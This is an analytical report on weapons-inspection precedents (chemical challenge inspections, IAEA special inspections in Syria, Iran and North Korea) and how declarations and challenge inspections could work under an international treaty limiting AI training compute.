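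Inspectors made much more progress after Assad fell in December 2024. They visited nine sites between March and June 2025, according to FDD (2025), an American advocacy group. That August, chemical weapons experts from the old government told the new authorities about undeclared items at another location, and a team went there early in 2026 (OPCW (2026)). The UK Foreign Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* welcomed the destruction of 42 munitions in August and the return of Syria's voting rights. Syria's treaty obligations had not changed, as the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR) notes, but its new government was willing to carry them out, as Romania's was in 1992.

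After the Salisbury poisoning in 2018, Britain invited OPCW experts on a technical assistance visit. The attack had happened on British territory, so the team could collect samples without asking Russia for anything. The experts confirmed what the poison was but did not report who had made or used it. Germany also requested OPCW assistance in 2020, when the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from another Novichok agent.

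In February 2026, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that Navalny, who died in a Russian prison in 2024, had been killed with epibatidine, a toxin found in some frogs. On 5 March they sent Russia a joint request for clarification through the OPCW's Executive Council. Russia replied on 13 March, and France sent a further letter in May, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

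The case of Sudan is still open. The United States concluded that the Sudanese army had used chemical weapons in 2024. In July 2026 it told the Executive Council that inspectors should have immediate and unrestricted access, and it confirmed a second round of sanctions, according to The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026). As far as is publicly known, the United States did not make the formal request that would have obliged Sudan to let inspectors in. Four African states had already asked Sudan for clarification, and Britain wanted Sudan to finish its national investigation.

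### Iran since June 2025

Iran has kept IAEA inspectors out of places they would normally visit without any special procedure. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined later that month. The day before the first strikes, Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it on the 13th but never got there. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), which draws on press reports of a confidential IAEA document.

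The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the attacks began. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors have not been able to check the uranium since. In the three months before the Board met in November 2026, they visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*). Nobody has shown that Iran diverted the material, and in October the Director General, Rafael Grossi, said the agency had seen no sign of rebuilding at the damaged plants.

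Iran's deputy foreign minister said on 15 November that the IAEA would get no access to Iran's damaged sites until the war that began in February 2026 had permanently ended. He suspected that the agency wanted to learn how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Iran's ambassador said that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical obstacle remained and accused Iran of "stonewalling".

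Iran's worry that inspections could help an attacker has some basis. An inspector's report on which tunnels survived would interest anyone planning another strike, and the agency's reports on Iran tend to leak. But refusing inspections would also protect Iran if it had moved the uranium to a secret plant. Demanding a special inspection would add little, because Iran is already refusing access that its safeguards agreement makes routine.

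### Testing the explanations

Tucker expected politics, the need to protect intelligence sources and fear of a retaliatory request to affect any decision to ask for a challenge inspection. Donald Mahley, a senior American arms control official, gave another reason in 2008, saying that Washington was worried about the political effects of a failed inspection (Arms Control Association, *The 2008 Chemical Weapons Convention Review Conference*, 2008).

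A government can be nearly certain that another state is cheating and still have good reason not to request an inspection. Suppose it thinks an inspection that finds nothing would harm it three times as much as a successful one would help. It should then request one only if it thinks the chance of success is above 75%. If it is 90% sure that the other state is cheating and thinks inspectors would have a 60% chance of finding the evidence, the chance of success is 54%.

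The cases fit this explanation fairly well. Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW official, thought that the epibatidine probably came from an ordinary laboratory, which could remove any traces before inspectors arrived (Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*). The IAEA had a much better chance of finding evidence in the two cases where it used special inspections. Romania had confessed, and North Korea could not easily get rid of a waste store whose contents would show how much plutonium it had separated.

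Governments have not always shared their intelligence with inspectors. In November 2026 the OPCW's Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, said her staff had not yet received sufficiently detailed information about Sudan and invited governments to send it confidentially, according to The Leader's *No Seat in The Hague* (2026). The United States may be protecting its sources, or its evidence may be weaker than its statements suggest. Sudan's state news agency took the second view. In 1993, however, the United States let the IAEA show American satellite photographs to the agency's Board. Sharing them was probably easier because the agency had found the original discrepancy itself.

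Russia's behaviour suggests that governments have reason to fear retaliation. After Germany reported the Novichok finding in 2020, Russia used the Convention to demand all of Germany's information about Navalny within ten days (Interfax's *Moscow demands Berlin provide all info on Navalny case within 10 days*). In July 2025, Russia itself requested a technical assistance visit to examine alleged Ukrainian attacks. A government that asked to inspect a Russian laboratory could expect Russia to ask to inspect one of its own. Fear of retaliation does not explain why the IAEA has been just as cautious, though, since the agency has no territory to inspect.

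Easier alternatives explain much of why states have not used their strongest inspection rights over chemical weapons. After the Salisbury poisoning in 2018, Britain got the answer it most needed without an inspection in Russia. In Syria the urgent questions were usually whether an attack had taken place and who was responsible, and inspecting a factory might not have answered them. But none of the alternatives gave inspectors a right to look for hidden weapons in the accused state. Syria's undeclared items stayed hidden for more than a decade after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

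The council is unlikely to block a challenge inspection, because that takes 31 of its 41 votes. The bigger problem is enforcing an inspection after a state refuses it. In 1993 the IAEA had evidence and its Board's support for an inspection in North Korea, but it was still denied access. Only the Security Council could have compelled North Korea to comply, and any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Russia is one of them, so it could veto any attempt to enforce an inspection on its own territory.

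For chemical weapons, the main reasons seem to be that inspections were unlikely to find anything and that easier procedures were available. For nuclear safeguards, the main reason is probably that nobody had a good plan for what to do if a state refused an inspection.

### Does an unused right still deter?

Supporters of challenge inspections argue that they discourage cheating even if nobody requests one. In January 2002 John Bolton, an American under secretary of state, called them "a deterrent to would-be violators". Tucker's report on the workshop that year describes them as a "safety net" meant to detect and so deter hidden production. It also records a worry among officials and analysts that the right would lose all credibility unless someone used it soon.

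Deterrence is hard to prove because a government that decides not to cheat leaves nothing to find. The best evidence would be documents or testimony showing that officials dropped or shrank a secret project because they feared an inspection. Evidence that states behaved differently when a request seemed likely would also help. No evidence of either kind is public. The OPCW might now be able to collect some, because its staff are interviewing people who worked on Assad's chemical weapons and could ask whether the possibility of a challenge inspection ever affected what they hid or where.

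The known cases are discouraging. Syria kept undeclared weapons while OPCW inspectors were visiting regularly, and North Korea hid plutonium from the IAEA even though the agency could ask for a special inspection. But these cases are a biased sample, since we only hear about the states that were not deterred.

Recent allegations also mostly involve small amounts of poison, or chlorine and tear gas, which a state can get without a secret factory. The risk of inspection may have kept governments from building large plants, which are the easiest violations for inspectors to confirm. But satellites, export controls and routine inspections would discourage large plants too, and many armies no longer have much use for chemical weapons.

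A possible violator would also consider how likely a request is. If there had been a 10% chance each year of a challenge inspection somewhere in the world, the chance of 29 years without one would be only about 5%. The true annual chance is therefore probably below 10%, and the chance for any single country is smaller still. The right may deter a little, but nothing in the record suggests that it deters much by itself.

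### Making inspections ordinary

Governments would be more likely to request challenge inspections if the requests were less dramatic. Tucker proposed that they first use these inspections to clear up ambiguities, such as whether a plant should have appeared in a declaration. The requesting government would not be accusing anyone of making weapons, so it would not be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. Such a request would also fit the Convention's terms, whereas the Council could stop a purely random inspection as frivolous.

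The first government to try this would still take a risk, because the target might treat even a polite request as an accusation and respond with a request of its own. Two friendly governments could avoid that by agreeing to challenge each other, which would at least set a precedent.

Regular exercises would be easier to arrange, and the OPCW needs them. At the end of May 2025, 51 of its 193 members had not told it where an inspection team could enter the country, and 107 had given no information about which radio frequencies inspectors could use. Another 20 had given no usable information about visas. Most inspectors also have to leave the OPCW after seven years, although since late 2024 it has been able to rehire some of them. The organisation trains for these missions every year. In May 2025, 13 inspectors practised complex scenarios with live chemical agents in Slovakia.

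Such training prepares inspectors for the technical work but not for an uncooperative government. In a more demanding version, each state in a group would agree to accept one practice inspection a year without knowing the date or site in advance. This would show whether hosts can meet the Convention's deadlines and how much inspectors can learn in 84 hours. But it would cost money, and states with something to hide would not volunteer.

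Another option is to let the inspectorate request inspections. The OPCW's Secretariat cannot start an investigation itself (OPCW 2025). Giving it that power would remove the fear of retaliation, but the IAEA's Director General has long been able to request special inspections and has demanded only one from an unwilling state.

The IAEA has had more success with complementary access under the Additional Protocol. Inspectors can use it to resolve an inconsistency without accusing anyone, so they have less need for special inspections. This works only where a state has accepted the protocol and applies it. Syria had no protocol in 2011, and Iran stopped applying its protocol in February 2021.

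## What would have to be declared under an AI treaty, and who would write the list?

No treaty yet obliges governments to declare their AI work to inspectors. Researchers have been drafting possible rules since at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* adapted principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. One of the most detailed drafts, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that thinks AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction if built soon. It proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban the largest training runs. Other researchers leave the treaty's purpose more open and concentrate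 on how states could check one another.

Most of these proposals start from computing power, or "compute". Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make, so chips are easier to count than software or ideas. The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, for example 10^25, or ten trillion trillion.

### Chips and data centres

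Under the MIRI draft, each government would have 120 days to submit a register of every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would give each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The government would update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors certified its destruction.

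Nuclear accounting combines an opening inventory, reports of changes and a physical count. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose a similar registry for AI chips, which inspectors would check by looking for a random sample of them.

Suppose the owner of Merrow, an invented data centre, declares 20,000 H100s but has secretly moved 400 of them elsewhere. If inspectors pick 100 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, they have an 87% chance of finding that at least one is missing (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The 400 chips could complete a run of 10^24 operations, the size at which the MIRI ban begins, in about a month.

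Inspectors cannot find undeclared chips this way. To find those, they would compare the register with the sales records of chip makers and server companies. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) also suggest checking customs data and bank reports of unusual purchases. They describe how a government could evade each check, for example by buying through shell companies, using older chips or making its own.

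The records already have a large gap. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and even the lower figure is five times the number Merrow holds. Future production would be easier to track, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips.

States would declare the location and computing capacity of their data centres. Satellites can detect a large site's buildings, electrical substations and waste heat, and an unexplained power line would give inspectors a reason to visit. Scher and colleagues suggest checking every aluminium smelter in case someone has converted one into a data centre. A determined government could try to hide a data centre by building it underground, pumping its heat into a lake or putting it inside a power station.

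How useful satellites and power records are for finding a cluster depends on its size. Scher and colleagues estimated how long training would take on clusters of different sizes and how hard each would be to find. The power figures are the number of chips multiplied by the 700 watts that one H100 uses, and they exclude cooling.

| H100s in the cluster | Power for the chips | Time to reach 10^24 operations | How hard it is to find |
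|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 0.7 MW | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 70 kW | 4 months | Probably quite hard |
| 16 | 11 kW | 2 years | Hard |

A cluster of 1,000 chips could therefore break the MIRI ban in under two weeks, and outsiders might never notice the building. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors should follow the chips from the factory instead of trying to spot secret data centres. They think searching for buildings might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips. The 2025 draft rates the chances of finding smaller sites higher, but it too relies mainly on the register.

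### Training runs

The MIRI draft requires a report before any training run above 10^22 operations. The report must include all the training code, all the data and an estimate of the number of operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, which in practice makes this a licensing system. The draft would ban runs above 10^24 operations and further training of an existing model above 10^23. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a milder example, in which developers of the largest models would publish how much compute they had used and how the models had performed in tests.

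The details of counting matter here as much as they did for chemical thresholds. The MIRI draft counts low-precision operations in full, so a developer could not halve its total by using less exact arithmetic. However, the draft does not state whether successive runs on the same model add up. A developer might try to train an old model ten more times, using just under 10^23 operations each time. Inspectors could refuse permission, but the rule seems to allow it.

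Under Baker and colleagues' approach, inspectors would verify that the declared work is what the owner claims, and then that no large amount of computing has gone undeclared. The nuclear system makes the same two checks, which it calls correctness and completeness. To check a declared run, inspectors could repeat parts of it on computers that both sides trust and compare the results. They would then add up the declared work and check whether the remaining chip time would be enough for a secret run.

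At Merrow, 20,000 chips working for 90 days provide 1.8 million chip-days. A run of 10^24 operations needs about 11,700 chip-days, or 0.65% of that total. To detect it, inspectors would have to account for chip use to better than 1%, and power meters are unlikely to be that precise. Wasil and colleagues think that rough energy measurements may catch only large violations. Scher and Thiergart add that power use is hard to use to tell training from other work if a government is trying to disguise the training.

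The method works much better for larger runs. Baker and colleagues limit their study to activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. A secret run on 5,000 of Merrow's chips for all 90 days would use a quarter of Merrow's capacity. The MIRI draft sets a much lower threshold and provides for continuous checks at each site to enforce it. The options include resident inspectors, cameras, and slow connections between chips, which would make large-scale training impractical.

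### Model evaluations

An evaluation tests what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. A declaration would identify the model, the tests and the results. To check it, someone would have to run the tests again, because purchase records, power use and satellite images don't show what a model can do.

Under the MIRI draft, the treaty's technical staff would run the tests, and other governments might receive only a summary. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tests in a protected part of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. This setup could also show that the tested model is the one the developer uses. They doubt that current chips could withstand an attack by a capable government, and they note that the science of evaluation is at an early stage.

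A developer could also leave its most dangerous model out of the declaration. The list of evaluated models can only be as complete as the account of training runs, which depends on the chip register.

AI inside weapons and other mobile equipment would be harder to include. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that regulating such devices in detail faces "severe political challenges".

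### How quickly a threshold ages

A kilogram of plutonium is as dangerous today as it was in 1971, but the compute needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling as developers find better methods. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of a threefold fall each year. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the rate was about fourfold.

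Suppose a treaty requires states to report every training run above 10^25 operations because models trained at that scale are worrying. The table shows how much compute an equally capable model would need later.

| Years after the line is set | If the need falls threefold a year | If it falls fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^23 |
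| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^23 |

After three years, a developer could train an equally capable model with one twenty-seventh of the compute, or one sixty-fourth at the faster rate, and would not have to report it. Both rates are averages, and a single discovery can reduce the compute needed much faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite.

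The limit on unregistered chips weakens over time in the same way. In 2025, sixteen H100s would have taken two years to perform 10^24 operations. Three years later, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in 27 days at the slower rate, or 11 days at the faster one. The run would still exceed the MIRI draft's 10^22 reporting threshold, but the chips would not be registered. After a little over four years at the slower rate, the run would no longer need reporting.

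To address this problem, Scher and colleagues propose banning research into more efficient training. The treaty's technical staff would also test medium-sized models to find out whether progress had continued. If the ban worked, the line would hardly need to change. But a research project may need only a few people and ordinary computers, so inspectors would find the ban much harder to verify than a register of chips.

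The threshold would have to change about every eight months, or every six at Amodei's rate, to stay within a factor of two of its original meaning. Adding the Novichok agents to the chemical treaty's lists took 19 months, and an AI threshold left unchanged for that long would end up nearly six times too high. Nobody has used the procedure for updating the Additional Protocol's lists.

A treaty could instead lower the threshold automatically each year unless governments agreed to stop. Anyone who wanted to keep the threshold unchanged would then have to secure that agreement. If progress slowed, though, the treaty would soon cover harmless work. A threshold of 10^25 operations that fell threefold a year would reach about 4 × 10^22 after five years. A lower threshold also covers more developers. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 operations.

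Baker and colleagues avoid a fixed number by defining "large-scale" as thousands of high-end chips used for months, because today's industrial hardware could later become consumer hardware. Their definition keeps up with the biggest developers without amendment, but a worrying ability would drop out of scope once developing it no longer took that much high-end hardware. The definition therefore suits rules about the most advanced AI better than rules about a particular danger.

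### The European Union's line

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already contains a reporting duty based on compute. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The count is cumulative, so dividing the training into several runs does not avoid the threshold. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk.

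The Commission can change the number. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. The Commission consults experts from the member states, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU, where national governments sit, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It considers factors such as the model's size, its training data and its number of users. This partly solves the problem of an ageing threshold, since the Commission can designate a powerful model trained with little compute without first changing the threshold. The power works best for products that companies sell openly in Europe. A treaty body could use a similar power only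 if it knew that the model existed, and a secret government project would have no customers who might reveal it.

### Who would hold the pen

Most of the research concerns verification tools. Baker and colleagues leave open how to write effective rules and which organisation should check them. Wasil and colleagues leave the design of the institution, including how it would make decisions, to future work. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assesses the IAEA's mechanisms one by one. Scher and colleagues do propose an answer, which would give two governments nearly all the power.

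The proposed treaty would have an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. A technical body would propose changes to definitions and thresholds, and either government could veto them. The technical body's head, the Director-General, could change a compute threshold immediately if waiting would endanger security, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. The two governments could also amend the treaty without asking anyone else. Other treaty members could make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years.

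This procedure could work much faster than any in the nuclear and chemical treaties, as long as Washington and Beijing agreed. If they stopped cooperating, the threshold would stay the same and be three or four times too high within a year. New START's joint commission had the same weakness and could not meet once Russia refused to attend.

The arrangement would also bind other countries to a list they had no vote on. Developing countries resisted this in the nuclear negotiations, where the body in charge had 35 members. Scher and colleagues argue that a small number of decision-makers can make changes faster, and they expect the Council to grow. Taiwan would be an awkward case, because one Taiwanese company makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Scher and colleagues suggest a side agreement like the one under which Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections. The new agreement would give Taiwan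 duties but apparently no vote.

The draft leaves several details to annexes that nobody has written, including a precise definition of an AI chip, the full list of chip-making equipment and the methods for monitoring factories. These annexes would determine much of what governments had to report. The technical body would also keep a list of approved training methods, and training runs above 10^22 operations could use only those methods. Unlike the chemical Schedules, which omit dangerous new chemicals when they are outdated, an outdated list of training methods would block harmless new ones.

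### Should AI companies help?

The strongest reason to involve companies is that they have information nobody else has. Scher and colleagues could find confident estimates of training compute for only some well-known models, because developers do not publish enough data. Officials deciding whether 10^25 operations is still the right threshold would need to know how much compute the latest models used and which new methods had reduced the amount needed. Companies could also warn them if a definition of an AI chip would cover gaming computers, or if a limit on connection speed would be easy to get around.

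The technical body would need people from the industry in any case. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and few people elsewhere have the same experience. Excluding company representatives would not exclude the companies' views if most of the body's staff had recently worked for those companies.

Chemical companies helped with the chemical weapons treaty after they had given up making weapons, whereas an AI treaty might restrict AI companies' main product. Baker and colleagues cite reporting that technology lobbyists turned the US Congress against AI regulation by arguing that strict rules would give China the advantage. The same companies would have an interest in a high threshold for declaration.

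Companies could get around the threshold without openly opposing it. The MIRI draft counts only the computing that adjusts a model, so using an older model to write training data would not count. A company that relied heavily on this method would have a strong reason to keep the definition as it is. The Director-General could also exempt activities considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, unless the Council objected. Companies would probably try to fit other work into those categories.

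A safer arrangement would require companies to supply the data and let them comment on draft definitions, while officials choose the numbers. Officials could ask several competitors the same question, since one company may be willing to point out loopholes in another's preferred wording. This would not work if the whole industry wanted the same thing, as it might with a higher threshold, so officials would then need their own tests of what smaller models can do.

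Governments, like companies, might leave their own facilities off the list. The MIRI draft would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, partly because armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres.

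## Would challenge inspections work for AI?

If a government kept a data centre off its AI declaration, a rival might learn of the site from a satellite image or a defector, but routine inspectors would have no right to go there. The chemical treaty has challenge inspections for this kind of case. Most of the detailed proposals for AI agreements include a similar tool. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce such agreements, compares eight proposals, six of which provide for challenge inspections.

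### What the proposals would allow

The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the most specific proposal. Any member with credible information about dangerous AI work could ask for an inspection, and the treaty's own analysts could also prompt one. The Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would have to approve the inspection unanimously. The draft is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention but changes most of its terms.

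| | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop an inspection | 31 of 41 Council members, with neither side voting | The United States or China alone |
| Longest wait to enter an undeclared site | 120 hours after the host learns the location | 24 hours after the Council's decision |
| Who inspects | Nobody from either of the two countries | People whom both sides have approved |
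| Searches of people leaving the site | No | Yes |
| Yearly limit | None | 20 in each country |

The 24-hour limit is less strict than it looks. China would hear of a request to inspect a Chinese site as soon as it reached the Council, and the draft sets no deadline for the Council's decision. If a government first raised its concern through the draft's dispute procedure, the other side would have five days to reply. Only countries outside the Council could have as little as one day's warning.

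The draft also does not list what inspectors may do inside, whereas the chemical treaty's rules on challenge inspections run to 61 paragraphs.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes two jobs for inspectors. They could visit an undeclared site to check a suspicion that it is a data centre. At declared data centres, they could look for unregistered chips and compare the building with its design plans to check for hidden rooms. A challenge inspection can only happen once someone suspects a particular place, and the paper warns that inspectors would still struggle to find a data centre that was under water or kept well secret.

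### Five days at a suspected data centre

Dunmere is an imaginary cold store whose owners have replaced the frozen food with 2,400 H100 chips, bought through shell companies. The chips alone draw about 1.7 MW. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations, as the MIRI draft does, but copies the chemical treaty's time limits, and the host takes all the time they allow.

| Hours since the host learned the location | What happens | Share of a 10^24 run that Dunmere could finish by then |
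|---|---|---|
| 12 | Inspectors land | 10% |
| 24 | The host starts recording vehicles that leave | 21% |
| 48 | Inspectors reach the perimeter | 41% |
| 120 | Inspectors go inside | All of it |

A training run that was 90% complete when the notice came would therefore end at about the time the inspectors landed. That same evening, the owners could send abroad the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and takes less than 15 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit line. The chemical treaty's exemption for people and private cars made sense for nerve agent, but it would let someone carry a model's weights out of the site.

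A more cautious owner would stop the job and start cleaning. The times below are rough estimates.

| Evidence | Time needed to get rid of it | What inspectors might find on day five |
|---|---|---|
| Power lines, transformers and cooling equipment | Weeks | Nearly all of it |
| 300 servers holding the chips | About a day, with a few lorries | The servers, or empty racks and cut cables |
| Logs of earlier work | Minutes to hours | Perhaps fragments on discs left behind |
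| Model files | Minutes | Probably nothing |
| The job that was running | Seconds | Nothing |

The servers are the most useful evidence that could disappear. A server with eight H100s weighs roughly 130 kg, so Dunmere's weigh about 39 tonnes in total, and the host does not have to record any lorry that leaves in the first 24 hours. A site with 100,000 chips would need about 65 full lorries, which satellite observers would be much more likely to notice, especially if an inspection had already been requested. Chemical challenge inspections also work better on large working factories.

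Inspectors would do better at a site the host had already declared. The chemical treaty requires the host to bring them to a declared plant within 24 hours of their landing and let them in within another three. They would then enter 39 hours after the host learned of the visit, compared with 120 at Dunmere. If the owners of Merrow, the invented data centre with 20,000 declared chips, hid another 2,400 behind a false wall, they would have much less time to move them.

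What inspectors could prove would also depend on what the treaty forbids. If the only breach is a banned training run, a hall full of idle chips proves very little. The MIRI draft bans clusters of more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, whatever they are doing. Under that rule, three servers forgotten at Dunmere would be enough to prove a violation. A treaty that relies on challenge inspections should probably make undeclared hardware the violation, because it is the evidence most likely to still be there when inspectors arrive.

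### Records that must exist first

Inspectors who arrive on day five need records that the site's owners cannot alter, so people outside Dunmere would have to keep them. The chip register and the makers' sales records could show that 2,400 chips went to a company with no declared data centre. An electricity supplier's meter readings could show that the building drew a steady load day and night for months, then that the load collapsed an hour after the notice arrived. A treaty could require suppliers to keep hourly readings for, say, two years. A state that owns the grid could falsify the readings, so the treaty body would need to receive them continuously.

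For declared sites, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on the cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The device computes a timestamped hash of all the traffic in and out. A hash is a short code that would change if anyone changed the data. The owner keeps the data, and the other side gets the codes, which do not reveal what customers wrote. If a question comes up later, the owner has to show that the declared work accounts for the recorded traffic.

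This would help at Merrow, though someone could still carry drives in and out by hand. Scher and Thiergart suggest joint monitoring of the entrances, which they think could be ready in under two years because data centres already have fences and cameras. Neither measure would help at Dunmere, since no one can install a recorder at a site they do not know about.

A treaty could also require a host to preserve evidence as soon as it learns of an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for challenge inspections contain no such duty, and checks at the site's exits must not unreasonably delay normal work. An AI treaty might forbid the host from deleting files or moving servers, and require it to copy its logs to sealed storage. This would not stop a cheating government from wiping a disc after notice, but inspectors could report the wiping itself as a breach without having to show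 what had been on the disc.

Witnesses can also provide evidence. Under the MIRI draft, members would have to protect anyone who reported a violation in good faith and offer asylum to that person's family as well. Confidentiality agreements could not prevent such reports. A technician who had installed 300 servers in a cold store might be a better source than anything left in the building, as experts from the old regime were in Syria.

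### Covering a computer

Managed access under the chemical treaty lets a host cover its computers and log them off, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. At the imaginary Ostrey chemical works, this would protect recipes and customer lists while leaving the reactors in view. At a data centre, it would hide the computers the inspectors had come to examine.

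The owner's fear is reasonable, though. A competitor who learned a chemical process would still have to build a plant, while one who copied a model's weights could use the model that day. Data centres also hold messages, medical records and company files belonging to customers who have nothing to do with the dispute.

The safest form of access for the owner would be a hardware count. Inspectors could walk the halls with every screen dark, count the servers, measure their power use and read the serial numbers on their cases. They would learn nothing about model weights or customers. They could establish whether the site had more chips than its owner had declared, but not what the chips had been used for.

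*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a slightly deeper check for the largest clusters, in which inspectors examine randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone has tampered with remote monitoring equipment. If 300 of Merrow's 2,500 servers had been altered, inspectors who chose 20 at random would have a 92% chance of picking at least one altered server (1 − 0.88²⁰). The method would be much weaker against a secret training job, because an operator could move the job to other servers within minutes of learning which ones the inspectors had picked, unless the inspectors could first stop everything running on the cluster.

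To learn what the chips had been doing, the two sides could agree on a program that reads the site's logs and tells inspectors only whether they contain a run above the limit. The inspectors would have to trust both the logs and the machine that ran the program, so reliable records have to come first. Testing the models themselves would expose far more information and might be less conclusive. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results mean much outside the settings tested (WUSF's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026)).

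*The Closing Window* (2026) considers two fallbacks in case rivals trust none of these methods. The chips' owner could show the other side every job that runs on them, or switch them off and let the rival's inspectors confirm it. Switching them off reveals almost nothing, but the owner loses all the income from the chips.

Anthropic has written rules for this kind of access. In October 2026 it agreed to let six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, see nearly everything its own risk assessors see. The arrangement excludes users' data, legal material and information about the models' design. METR will publish its analysis. Anthropic cannot prevent this, but it can require METR to black out information in a few categories defined in advance, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

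Defining the categories beforehand is a good idea for a treaty too, since it leaves less to argue about during an 84-hour visit. But METR came by invitation, and Anthropic chose what to exclude. A host government facing a rival's inspectors would want to exclude more, and the inspectors may need to know a model's design to work out how much computing went into it.

### How far the precedents reach

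The case for borrowing from older treaties rests on the hardware. Few factories make the chips, the largest sites are hard to hide, and New START's inspectors also counted objects in buildings. Wasil and colleagues see that treaty's small number of tightly structured inspections as a suggestive precedent for data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says governments could start physical inspections now, although these take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The same paper cites a scale for auditing AI companies whose top level combines short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. The scale's developers call that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

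Civilian use makes challenge inspections harder for AI than for chemicals. Almost every AI chip has a lawful job, and switching it to a banned one takes only a command. At a chemical plant, a manager can show that a suspicious building has no supply pipes. The nearest equivalent in a data centre is slow cabling. With 2025 methods, slow cables are enough to run a finished model but not to train a large one. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any data, but a new method for training over slow cables could make the check worthless.

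The two leading AI powers would also be the two most important countries to inspect. Washington and Moscow were in a similar position and let each other's inspectors in under START I and New START, but only to sites that the host had declared at some point. The agreements of the 1970s had relied on satellites because the Soviet Union objected to on-site inspection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* puts trial inspections in the fifth phase of its plan for an international AI agency, and notes that the IAEA needed thirteen years to agree on its 1971 model. If an AI agreement took that long, the technology would be very different by the time it was finished.

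Challenge inspections seem best suited to finding a large, undeclared stock of chips. They are a poor way to learn what a known data centre computed last week, so a treaty that requires this information would have to rely on permanent monitoring.

### Who could block a request, and who could aim one

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory. To monitor each other, each would run its own intelligence effort, and could also place auditors in selected high-risk organisations and interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics. These methods may well be better than a challenge inspection for routine assurance, but they would not get anyone into a secret military site that the host refused to discuss.

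Other members would be more exposed than the United States and China. If those two agreed, they could send inspectors to any other member up to 20 times a year, and no other government would have a vote. Their two-member panel would be even smaller than the five-member panel for screening requests that most delegations in Geneva called discriminatory in the 1980s.

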